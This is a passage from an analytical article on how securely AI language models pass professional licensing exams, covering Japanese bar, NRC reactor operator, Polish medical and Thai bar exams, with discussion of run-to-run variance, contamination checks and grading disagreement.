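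The five results may not be fully independent, since a badly worded prompt, for example, could lower the score in every subject at once. If the model always cleared either all five subjects or none, it would clear them all 87% of the time, so the true figure lies between 49% and 87%.

A model that gets only about half the items right in every subject would usually miss a 60% pass mark even without subject minimums. Minimums matter more for models with uneven knowledge, like those that failed the Korean pharmacist exam because of their law scores. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly in four subjects and a 50% chance in the fifth. It will average about 82% and is almost certain to reach the pass mark and the other four minimums. It still has a 13% risk of failing, almost entirely because of the fifth subject, which has 20 of the 100 items.

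A wide margin in a short subject can be less secure than a narrow one on the whole exam. A model with a true level of 55% in a 20-item subject is 15 points above the minimum but will fall short of it about 6% of the time. A model with a true level of 65% on a 295-item exam is 5 points above the pass mark but will fall short of it about 3% of the time.

### Accuracy and consistency of pass decisions

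Exam researchers use two measures to estimate how secure a pass is. Decision accuracy is how often an exam passes candidates who truly meet the standard and fails those who don't. Decision consistency is how often two equivalent exams would give the same candidate the same pass-or-fail result.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, estimated both for 147 medical students in Heidelberg. The students had to pass each of three exams, two written and one practical. Each exam was fairly reliable, with a standard reliability coefficient above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the students' true levels and simulate their results on equivalent exams.

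About 94.7% of students would get the same overall result twice. That sounds excellent, but only 5.3% fail in the first place, so two unrelated sets of results with that failure rate would already agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining room for agreement the exam achieves:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.947 - 0.900}{1 - 0.900} \approx 0.47.$$

A little more than half of the students who failed would pass an equivalent set of exams, but this can't be seen from raw agreement. *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions*, a study of a Canadian exam for doctors trained abroad, uses a consistency of 0.80 or above as the goal, which the Heidelberg exams would easily meet.

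The Heidelberg figures also show that requiring candidates to pass several parts lets fewer unqualified students through but fails more qualified ones. On the individual exams, about a third of the students below the standard passed, and at most 2% of qualified students failed. With all three exams combined, 17% of the students below the standard passed, and 3.5% of qualified students failed. Retakes have the opposite effect. If students could repeat each exam twice without learning anything in between, more than half of those below the standard would eventually pass, and almost no qualified student would fail.

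Douglas and Mislevy (2010) point out in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores* that methods designed for a single score can't produce these estimates. Möltner and colleagues used Douglas and Mislevy's simulation method. *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (Douglas, 2007) describes it in four steps. The researcher fits a statistical model to the scores, simulates new scores from it, applies the pass rule to them and counts how often the results agree. In Douglas's simulations, compensatory rules performed well under almost all conditions, while the results for other rules depended more on the conditions.

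Published reliability figures usually describe an exam's total score. *Item difficulty index, discrimination index, and reliability of the 26 health professions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient, for Korea's 2024 health exams. It was 0.942 for the 320-item physician exam, 0.936 for the 295-item nursing exam and at least 0.880 for every exam analysed. The paper doesn't give figures for single subjects.

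A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives a rough idea. If an exam has reliability $r$, a part with a fraction $k$ of the items has a reliability of about

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For 20 of the 295 nursing items, this comes to 0.50, so about half of the variation in candidates' scores on those items is error. The estimate assumes the 20 items resemble the rest of the exam, which may not be true of law items.

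Precision depends on the difficulty of the items as well as their number. In *IRT-based analysis of test validity and academic competency for educational practice*, Chae, Lee and Han (2023) analysed four subjects in a mock exam for doctors of Korean medicine. The two subjects with 16 items measured students of average ability more precisely than the two with 24, because more of their items were of suitable difficulty. This finding is tentative because the sample included only 40 students.

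These coefficients describe how well an exam separates human candidates, so a tester shouldn't apply them directly to language models, whose abilities may vary much more. The tester can measure a model's consistency by running it on the exam again.

### Four runs of a Japanese legal model

In *XLaw-JP-27B*, Shin (2026) estimated how secure a model's pass was on the 77-question multiple-choice paper of the Japanese bar exam. The model, also called XLaw-JP-27B, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Before it answers, a search program finds relevant passages in 8,141 laws and about 31,000 case summaries. Shin also trained the model on 150 of its own correct answers to papers from 2019 to 2023, along with 91 contract reviews. The full system answers each question four times, using a different seed for its random choices each time, and submits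 the most common answer.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 93 | 81 | 99 |
| Average human candidate | – | 102.1 | 118.1 |
| XLaw-JP-27B, average of single runs | 115.0 | 105.0 | 115.8 |
| XLaw-JP-27B, vote of four runs | 129 | 120 | 130 |
| Vote, points above the pass mark | 36 | 39 | 31 |

*Points out of 175, from Shin. The human average for 2025 comes from exam preparation schools.*

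The voting system passed all three papers and met every subject minimum, but single runs were less secure. When the same system took the same paper with four different seeds, its best and worst scores typically differed by 10 to 16 points. An earlier version, with a weaker search program and no extra training, averaged 96.8 points in 2024 and 103.8 in 2026. Both averages were above the pass mark, but the worst runs, at 88 and 94 points, were below it, so a single run in either year could have produced a pass or a fail.

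The final system's weak point was constitutional law. Its four single runs on the 2025 paper scored between 98 and 113 points, far above the pass mark of 81, but two failed because they got 18 and 19 points in constitutional law, where the minimum was 20. The vote got 26 in that subject. Shin concludes that voting removes the risk, but in 2026 the vote got only 22 points in constitutional law, 2 above the minimum, even though its total was 31 points above the pass mark.

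Shin describes XLaw-JP-27B as the only system tested that passed in all three years. However, XLaw-JP-27B used voting, while the three rival models had only one run each. One rival, LLM-jp-4.1 33B, failed only the 2026 paper, by 7 points, which is less than the usual spread between seeds. Two of XLaw-JP-27B's own four runs failed in 2025. There is good evidence that XLaw-JP-27B scores higher than its rivals, but its perfect pass record is partly due to voting.

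A vote also gives a single result that could have come out differently. When Shin improved the search program, the vote's score rose from 108 to 123 points on the 2024 paper but fell from 126 to 118 on the 2026 paper, although the average run improved on both. A tester needs several separate four-run votes to estimate how much their scores vary.

A pass mark that changes each year can correct for differences in difficulty. The average human candidate scored 16 points more in 2026 than in 2025, but the pass mark rose by 18. The system's highest score, 130, therefore came with its smallest margin, so comparing raw scores across years would be misleading about when its pass was most secure.

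Shin also compared scores on older and newer exam papers to check whether the underlying model had memorised answers that had been public for years. Without the search program or extra training, the model scored between 69 and 94 points on the 2019 to 2023 papers, averaging 83.4, and 88 on the 2026 paper. With the search program, it scored between 104 and 131 on the older papers and 104 on the 2026 paper. These results show no clear advantage on older papers, but they can't rule out a small one, because each score comes from a single run and the papers differ in difficulty.

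This uncertainty probably doesn't matter for the strongest models on this exam. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 173 points in 2024 and 171 in 2026. A model that loses only 4 points in total can't be near any subject minimum.

### Fourteen reactor operator exams

Repeating one exam paper shows how much results vary between runs, but seeing how they depend on the questions requires several papers. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) used fourteen in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor operators to score at least 80%, without rounding up. The study covers the general section on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, but a licence also requires a written exam on the candidate's own plant and an operating test.

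The researchers used every March paper from 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised water reactors and seven for boiling water reactors. Each had 50 four-option questions, some with diagrams. Three questions were missing from the public copies, leaving 697. On the three papers with 49 questions, a model still needed 40 correct answers, because 39 is only 79.6%.

The researchers tested eight versions of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google that can process images. They fine-tuned some versions on 3,577 questions from the NRC's question bank, with explanations written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, after removing bank questions whose text matched a test question. For some versions, a search program supplied passages from official engineering handbooks, either in fixed lengths or as whole sections. Two versions were also trained on examples that included such passages. The model ran without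 randomness, and unreadable answers counted as wrong.

The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracies, gives the number of papers each version would pass on average if it had the same chance of answering every question correctly.

| Version | Accuracy | Papers passed, of 14 | Passes expected from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% | 0 | 0.0 |
| Original, fixed-length passages | 62.3% | 0 | 0.1 |
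| Original, whole sections | 64.6% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 | 3.9 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed-length passages | 79.8% | 8 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuned, whole sections | 77.6% | 5 | 5.6 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, fixed-length | 77.5% | 5 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, whole sections | 75.5% | 4 | 3.8 |

*Accuracies and passes from Hwang and colleagues.*

Fine-tuning clearly helped, since no version passed a paper without it. The best version passed eight papers, but a model whose true level is almost exactly at the pass mark should pass about half of its exams. Hwang and colleagues similarly say that the system approaches the standard without reliably meeting it, and that nobody would call a human who passed 8 of 14 sittings reliably qualified.

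They prefer pass counts to pooled accuracy because the regulator judges each paper separately. As an example, they note that the best version was slightly more accurate on pressurised water reactors than on boiling water reactors (80.2% against 79.3%) but passed only three of the seven pressurised water papers, compared with five of the seven for boiling water. They attribute the accuracy gap almost entirely to one boiling water paper, on which the model scored 68%. However, chance could easily produce a difference of two passes when the model is this close to the pass mark. Neither comparison shows that the model knows more about one type of reactor. On this exam, which has no subject minimums, the pass counts add little to what accuracy already shows.

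The count of eight passes is also sensitive to small changes. If the NRC rounded scores to the nearest whole percent, the best version would have passed nine papers. It would also have passed nine after the researchers removed 93 test questions that resembled training questions, although its accuracy barely changed.

Differences between years are hard to interpret for the same reason. Nine of the 16 results on the March 2019 papers were passes, compared with none of the 16 in March 2017. This may overstate the difference in difficulty, because both 2017 papers had only 49 usable questions and four of the fails were scores of 39.

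Hwang and colleagues trained each fine-tuned version only once. They say a different training seed could account for differences of two or three points between versions, which is enough to gain or lose several passes when scores are near the pass mark.

### Repeating the test and reporting the result

A tester should decide how many runs to do before seeing any scores, and then report every run. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to stop after the first passing score. A model with a 40% chance of passing each run will pass at least one of five runs 92% of the time.

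The same effect appears on much easier questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that repeatedly asks models simple questions. The best model answered just over 92% of the question groups correctly every time. When one correct answer in several tries was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%, so their scores hardly differed.

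Four runs can reveal a large spread, but they can't show that a pass is secure. A model that passes only half of its runs will pass four in a row about 6% of the time. Twenty passes in a row are much stronger evidence, because a model with an 86% chance of passing each run would do that only 5% of the time. Repeated runs are cheap for a small model; Shin's four runs of one exam paper cost about $2.60.

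Running the model more times on a 20-item subject doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having so few questions, so the tester should add papers from other years. Five years of papers provide 100 items, which reduces the standard error of a 50% score from 11 percentage points to 5. For questions on law, the tester should check that later amendments haven't changed the correct answers.

With these results, a tester can adapt Douglas's method to estimate the probability of passing:

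1. Pick a year at random and use its pass mark and subject minimums.
2. For each subject, draw the official number of items from that year's paper, allowing repeats.
3. For each item, pick the model's answer from one of its runs at random.
4. Score the simulated exam under the full official rule.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count the share of passes.

If the system uses voting, step 3 should draw from separate votes, not single runs. The estimate is limited by the exam papers it uses, since three or four years of papers can't show the full range of difficulty. It is still more informative than a single pass or fail result, especially if the tester also reports the margin in each subject and how often each condition caused a fail. For XLaw-JP-27B in 2025, the tester would report that two of four single runs passed and that the other two failed because of constitutional law.

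### Human candidates and the single sitting

Human candidates are judged on one sitting, but their results are uncertain too. *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of oral exams in computer science, found a correlation of only about 0.31 between students' scores on two exercises, partly because the exercises covered different material. Average scores over two sittings matched the students' wider academic results better than scores from either sitting alone.

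Licensing bodies still enforce the pass mark strictly. fnnews' *Medical licensing exam candidate who failed by 0.1 point demands disclosure* (2026) describes a Korean candidate who narrowly failed the clinical skills exam and went to court to see the scoring criteria. The court ruled that the criteria could stay secret.

If a tester chooses the paper, the settings and the rule in advance, runs the model once and gets a passing result, the tester can fairly say that the model passed that paper. Requiring twenty passes would hold the model to a stricter standard than any human candidate. For the same reason, testers shouldn't compare a model's best result in several attempts with the human pass rate at a single sitting.

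A claim that the model can reliably pass needs more evidence. Regulators accept some wrong decisions about humans because repeated exams are expensive and candidates must also complete training and supervised work. A tester can rerun a model on the same paper from exactly the same state, whereas a human candidate would remember some of the questions. A lucky pass by a model could also mislead everyone who decides to use it, while a lucky pass by one candidate affects that person's clients.

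## Checking what the correct answers rest on

A model that has memorised the answer key will pass the same exam every time, so repeating the test can't show whether it has the knowledge the exam is meant to measure. Models can also answer correctly by using clues in the answer options or by guessing what an image shows from the text around it. To check for these problems, testers search for the questions in training data, use newer exams, or change the questions and ask them again.

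### Searching training data for the questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The usual check is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words. A program looks for these runs in the training text and flags the question if it finds enough of them.

This method misses translations and reworded questions, and a stock phrase can make it flag a question that was never in the data. A match also doesn't show that the answer appeared next to the question, or that the model learned it. The biggest problem is that the tester needs the training data, which most AI companies keep secret.

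Hong and colleagues searched FineWeb2, a public collection of web text, for questions from their benchmark, KMMLU-Pro, and from the older KMMLU. They flagged 1.88% of KMMLU and nothing in KMMLU-Pro, which they describe as having "contamination-free integrity". Their KMMLU result suggests that this description is too strong. All of KMMLU came from websites, so a search that flagged so little of it must miss most of what is online. The KMMLU-Pro questions are also online, as PDFs on government sites, and a company could have trained on them without using FineWeb2.

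KMMLU had other faults that pushed accuracy in both directions. About 5.4% of the test set was duplicates, and a similar share overlapped with the training questions supplied with the benchmark. Training a model on those questions would therefore expose it to part of the test. Models did much better on questions that gave away the answer than on clean ones, but worse on questions that were ill-posed, unclear or had notation errors.

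A tester who can't see the training data can still check how easy the answers are to find. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 LEK, the exam that medical graduates in Poland must pass to practise. Of the 194 pages they retrieved, 169 contained the same question or an equivalent one, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. Many of the others were paid study sites that hide the answers.

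These numbers allow a rough worst-case estimate. If a model has memorised a share $q$ of the answers and scores $s$ overall, its accuracy on the other questions is

$$a = \frac{s-q}{1-q}.$$

With $q$ = 36/194, or 18.6%, a model could reach the LEK's pass mark of 56% by getting only 46% of the other questions right, so memorisation on that scale could produce an undeserved pass. It matters much less for Qwen3.5-122B, the best model in the study, which averaged 87.1% on the LEK and would still have 84% accuracy on the remaining questions. Its accuracy on the rest would fall to the pass mark only if it had memorised about 71% of the exam.

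### Exams held after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data end. The model can't have memorised a question first published after that date, so a sharp fall in its score on later exams would suggest that it had memorised questions from earlier exams. The tester has to turn off web search, because the model could otherwise look up the answer key.

The newer exam might simply be harder. Human scores can correct for this if the same kind of candidates sat both exams. Writing $M$ for the model's score and $H$ for the average human score, the unexplained loss is

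$$(M_{\text{old}}-M_{\text{new}})-(H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}).$$

If a model drops from 80% to 74% while human candidates drop from 65% to 60%, only one point is left to explain.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) used human scores in this way to compare models on Vietnam's 2025 and 2026 state school exams. The 2025 exams had been public for over a year, while the 2026 exams were new. Across ten subjects, the models showed no detectable loss on the new exams. The paper rightly treats this as a null result, not as proof that the training data were clean, since ten subjects may be too few to reveal a small effect.

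Other comparisons, with weaker designs, also found little sign that models do better on older questions. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after the model's cutoff as on older ones. However, GPT-5.4 had only three such newer questions. Lasik and colleagues saw no decline in performance on recent English versions of the Polish medical and dental exams. Shin compared XLaw-JP-27B's results across exam years and found no clear advantage on older papers.

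Lasik and colleagues also asked six models to pick the original exam question out of several altered versions. A model that has seen the original should recognise it more often. For Llama 3.3 70B, estimated contamination was 17.5% to 18% for the 2015 exams and 13.5% to 18% for the 2026 exams. The model couldn't have seen the 2026 papers in training, so much of the 2015 estimate could also be false positives. Polish examiners reuse questions, however, so a new exam can include some that a model has already seen, which may explain part of the 2026 estimate.

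If parliament changes a rule after a model's cutoff, the model may lose points on a new law exam because its knowledge is out of date, even if it never memorised an old answer. A tester should therefore read the questions the model got wrong before attributing the lower score to contamination.

The safest option is to write new questions. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners wrote three questions and reference answers before collecting any responses, so no language model could have seen them. In a pass-or-fail test, however, a pass mark set for an official paper may not suit a new one.

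### Asking image questions without the images

A model can also get a question right without using the evidence it is supposed to interpret. Xun and colleagues tested this on all 2,579 image questions in JMed48k's evaluation set. They asked 20 models each question twice, with and without its images, and kept the text the same. For each model, a question then has one of four outcomes: right both times, right only with the images, right only without them, or wrong both times.

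| Model | Right both times | Right only with images | Right only without | Wrong both times | Net gain from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.2% | 26.6% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.5% | 24.9% | 4.5% | 15.1% | 20.4 |
| Qwen3.5 VL 397B | 43.9% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.2% | 12.2% | 7.5% | 33.1% | 4.7 |
| Hulu-Med 4B | 14.8% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 68.9% | 0.3 |

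*Selected models, from Xun and colleagues. Gains are in percentage points.*

The net gain from images is the share of questions a model got right only with them minus the share it got right only without them. It can be close to zero even when the images affect many answers. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, gained almost nothing overall, but removing the images changed whether it was right on 16.3% of the questions.

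That pattern could mean that the model uses the images but is misled by them as often as it is helped, or that it ignores them and its answers change for other reasons. To tell these explanations apart, Xun and colleagues looked at 185 questions whose answer options are images. Guessing would get about 20.4% of them right. The eight medical models averaged 19.8%, the open general models 43.8% and the proprietary ones 58.6%. The medical models as a group therefore seem to make little use of images.

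Xun and colleagues also report that every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below 10% on 52 questions with chemical structures as options, and conclude that none can reliably read such structures. This result is hard to believe. Gemini would have missed at least 47 of these questions, but its 93.0% on all 430 pharmacy image questions means it missed only about 30. If the 52 questions come from the pharmacy exam, as their subject suggests, the two results contradict each other, and a scoring fault is a likely explanation.

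GPT-5's gain also depends on how refusals are scored. Without the images, it declined to answer 11.2% of the questions, usually because the figure was missing, and Xun and colleagues marked these as wrong. Excluding refusals reduces its gain from 22.9 to 17.0 points. For GPT-5 mini, which refused 20.3%, the gain falls from 23.1 to 12.2. When told to guess, both models got about 25% right, slightly better than chance, so refusing was reasonable.

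The effect of removing images varied widely between professions.

| Exam | Image questions | Accuracy with images | Without | Loss | Loss on the whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 568 | 87.5% | 81.8% | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Dentist | 771 | 57.2% | 49.2% | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Pharmacist | 430 | 76.5% | 45.0% | 31.6 | 7.9 |
| Nurse | 51 | 70.3% | 35.0% | 35.3 | 1.5 |
| Public health nurse | 36 | 72.2% | 32.4% | 39.8 | 2.6 |

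*Averages for six proprietary models, from Xun and colleagues. Losses are in percentage points. The last column multiplies the loss by the share of questions with images.*

Questions on the physician exam often come with a scan, but the text also describes the patient's symptoms and test results, which may be enough for a diagnosis. In public health nursing, 35 of the 36 image questions use a chart, graph or table, and the text rarely gives the data. The exact figure of 39.8 points is unreliable with so few questions, but the difference from the physician exam is too large to be due to chance alone.

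Few of these losses would turn a pass into a fail. Dentistry comes closest, because the average loss of 3.5 points is about the same as Claude Sonnet 4's margin over the median pass mark.

### What a correct answer without the image proves

One physician question shows a chart of kidney disease severity and asks what the categories A1 to A3 measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered "protein in the urine" both times. A doctor who knows the classification wouldn't need the chart either, so the answer reflects legitimate medical knowledge.

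If a model answers a question correctly without its image, it didn't need the image to choose that option. It may have known the medicine, remembered the question, noticed a clue in the options or guessed. The result doesn't prove that the model ignored the image when it had one. But the question provides little evidence that a model can read images, since a model that can't see them could also get it right.

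Answering correctly only when the image is included is better evidence that the model used it, especially if this happens on many questions. Another question includes a graph of hormone levels during and after pregnancy. With the graph, Gemini identified the prolactin line from its repeated peaks after birth, but without it, the model chose a different pregnancy hormone.

Images can also lead to wrong answers. One question describes a 25-day-old girl who vomits after feeding but is gaining weight normally. Without her X-ray images, Gemini correctly recommended laying her on her right side. With them, it wrongly identified a twisted bowel and chose emergency surgery.

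### Microsoft's stress tests

Researchers at Microsoft made further changes to image questions in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on case questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones.

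Most of the other tests used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer from the text alone. Many just ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the images, nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. The prompt told models to reply only with an option, which discouraged them from saying that the image was missing, so GPT-5 guessed partly because of the instructions.

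Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell as they replaced more of them, reaching 20.0% when they replaced all four. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the new wrong options were easy to rule out. The fall to chance is good evidence that the original set of options helped the model. The model may have remembered the set from a published question or worked out which option the others were designed to resemble, but this experiment doesn't show which.

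Two other tests are less convincing:

- Changing the order of the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images by 5.7 points. That is only ten questions, o4-mini's accuracy didn't change, and GPT-5 did slightly better with the new order when it had the images.
- Swapping the image for one that matched a wrong option, on 40 questions, should have changed the correct answer. GPT-5 dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. The new images may have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

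The researchers conclude that high scores reflect test-taking tricks more than medical understanding. The results show that models use tricks when the image is missing, but are weaker evidence of what models do when they have the image, as they would in an exam. Journal questions also have no official pass mark, so these drops in score can't show whether a model would have failed a licensing exam.

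### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still answer when the expected option was missing. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

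All six models did worse on the altered version. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, but the article's text and table don't match on how much each one lost. The confidence intervals also look wrong, because their endpoints are all multiples of 1/74, although the test had 68 questions.

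On the original questions, every model scored far above the 60% usually needed to pass the American exam. On the altered questions, three models fell below 60% and a fourth scored 61.8%. If a whole exam consisted of altered questions like these, about half of the models would fail.

The altered version is harder even for someone who reasons well, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. The original requires the candidate to find the best option, while the altered version requires rejecting every remaining option, including one that may be reasonable but not ideal. Someone with a 90% chance of correctly rejecting each of four options would reject all four 66% of the time, if the decisions are independent. The researchers didn't give the questions to doctors, so we don't know how much human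 scores would have dropped.

A model's general tendency to choose or avoid "none of the answers is correct" can also affect the result. Lasik and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on many more questions, and MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish LEK, which is above the pass mark. The researchers attribute the gain to a bias towards the "none" option. A fairer test would also add this option to questions where the right answer is still available, so that a model would lose points by always or never choosing it.

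Most models did much worse. Lasik and colleagues changed two other kinds of questions. Where the options were combinations such as "1 and 2", models had to list all the true statements. Where an option said that several others were correct, the researchers removed it and asked for every correct answer. They altered over half of the LEK questions in one of these three ways.

| Model | Right answer present | Replaced by "none" | Whole LEK, original | Whole LEK, partly altered |
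|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 88.3% | 52.8% | 87.1% | about 70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 85.8% | 48.1% | 84.7% | about 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4% | 12.6% | 78.2% | about 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4% | 37.7% | 75.9% | about 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.5% | 9.9% | 72.0% | about 44% |

*From Lasik and colleagues. The last column is an estimate from their results, with all three kinds of changes and the other questions left as they were. The pass mark is 56%.*

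All five models score below the 56% pass mark on the questions where "none" is correct. On the whole exam, the two strongest would still pass and the other three would fail. Language can also affect close results. On the English version of the LEK, Qwen3.5-122B got 57.0% of the "none" questions right, just above the pass mark.

These drops probably overstate the problem, because the models had to reply with option letters and couldn't reason first. Llama 3.3 70B lost 38 points in Bedi and colleagues' experiment, where it could reason, but 68 on the English LEK, where it couldn't. The questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that reasoning helps a lot. The two models that Bedi and colleagues classed as reasoning models also lost the least. Lasik and colleagues didn't test flagship commercial models such as Claude or GPT-5, whose scores can drop further before they fail.

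None of this invalidates the original passes, because human candidates also see the right answer among the options. But it matters for anyone who wants to use the model at work, for example to diagnose a patient without five options to choose from.

Removing the answer options is closer to that situation. Lasik and colleagues did this with LEK questions that made sense without them, and Qwen3.5-122B got 68.0% right, as marked by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a check on 743 answers from weaker models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220. If it overcounted Qwen3.5-122B's correct answers by the same proportion, the real figure would be about 55%, one point below the pass mark.

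## Written papers and practical tests

Many licences require later exam stages without answer options, which lawyers and doctors don't get at work either. A model that passes the multiple-choice stage of such an exam has only qualified for the next stage. Trainee GPs in Britain, for example, have to pass simulated consultations and workplace assessments as well as a knowledge test. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, made this point in the medical magazine Pulse about a study that imitated only the knowledge test.

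Later stages are also harder to score. A program can check multiple-choice answers against a key, but essays and consultations require judgment. Experts are expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the grader, and the score then depends on the grader as well as on the answers.

### Japan's written bar paper

The written part of the Japanese bar exam gives candidates a long description of a dispute and asks them to find the legal issues, apply the law and argue for a conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each compulsory subject, mark answers by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus.

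Each model answered the 21 compulsory questions from 2021 to 2023 in three ways: with the question alone, with sample answers to other questions, and with both sample answers and the text of relevant laws. The graders used score bands that roughly follow the official ones: excellent (75–100), good (58–74), adequate (42–57) and poor (0–41). A score below 25% in the real exam means instant failure.

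Of the 189 answers, 162 were poor, 17 adequate, 10 good and none excellent. The average score was 25.6, barely above the level for instant failure. All three models did best when they had the sample answers and the laws.

| Subject | Claude 3 Opus | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | 49.7 | 50.7 | 25.0 |
| Administrative law | 51.0 | 33.7 | 22.3 |
| Commercial law | 47.0 | 39.0 | 26.7 |
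| Criminal procedure | 38.7 | 28.7 | 17.3 |
| Criminal law | 31.3 | 20.3 | 9.0 |
| Civil procedure | 27.3 | 22.7 | 17.7 |
| Civil law | 14.7 | 18.3 | 5.3 |
| Average | 37.1 | 30.5 | 17.6 |

*Scores out of 100 with sample answers and laws, averaged over three years, from Choi and colleagues.*

Claude 3 Opus had the highest average but scored far below 25% in civil law. That score alone might fail it, depending on how the official rule groups the subjects. If the 25% minimum applied to civil law, commercial law and civil procedure together, Claude's combined score of 29.7% would meet it.

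The civil law scores are also hard to interpret because only one person marked them. All three models may have been bad at civil law, or that grader may have been stricter than the others. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing the models' scores with those of human candidates, since they couldn't fully reproduce the official marking.

Judging by the graders' comments, format problems were easier to fix than poor application of the law. When models saw only the question, graders complained about format, such as bullet points instead of full arguments, in 10 of the 36 answers with comments. With sample answers, this fell to 2 of 32. Complaints that a model had applied the law poorly to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%, and to 28% when the models also had the laws. Those laws were a substantial hint, because finding the relevant law is part of the exam and one of the researchers had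 picked them out with the help of published answers.

A law graduate then checked every reference to a law or court decision. About 15% of the 2,575 references to laws were false, as were 67% of the 441 references to court decisions. GPT-4o had a much lower rate of false references than o3 but scored much lower. Given only the question, it made about 5 references per answer, while o3 made about 32.

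Choi and colleagues conclude that models' ability to write a coherent legal argument falls far short of their results on earlier legal benchmarks. That conclusion is fair for these three models, but the newest dates from April 2025. Current models, which get nearly full marks on the multiple-choice paper, would probably do better on the written one too.

### Where Thai examiners disagreed

The Thai bar exam consists entirely of essays, each marked out of 10. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 42 law students and bar candidates and eight language models sat a three-question mock exam. The examiners didn't know that any of the participants were models. A conventional pass on three questions is 15 of 30 points. Three of the eight models passed, although the paper's text counts only two. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 20 points, and GPT-5.4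 Pro got 16. Fifteen of the 42 human participants passed.

The official grading scale is based on both the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. A correct answer earns 0–1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if some of it is acceptable, 5–6 if it is acceptable, 7–8 if it is good and 9–10 if it is very good. A wrong answer can still earn 2–4 points if the reasoning is good.

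All three examiners and 26 models then graded the same 15 answers, using the same question, official scale and reference answer. They agreed fairly well on most answers, but not on three answers to a company law question. These three reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the decisive section of the law, which protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The scale has no set deduction for that omission.

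| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

*Scores out of 10, from the Thai study.*

Examiner A considered reasoning unusable if it did not name the decisive section. Examiners B and C thought the candidates had understood the point without naming the section. Of the 26 model graders, 22 gave these answers an average score of at least 5, and none gave an average as low as Examiner A's.

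This disagreement can decide whether a candidate passes. A candidate who needs 15 points and has 10 from the other two questions would fail under examiner A with any of the three disputed answers, but pass under examiners B and C and all three models in the table. In a real session with ten questions, a single disputed answer would matter less.

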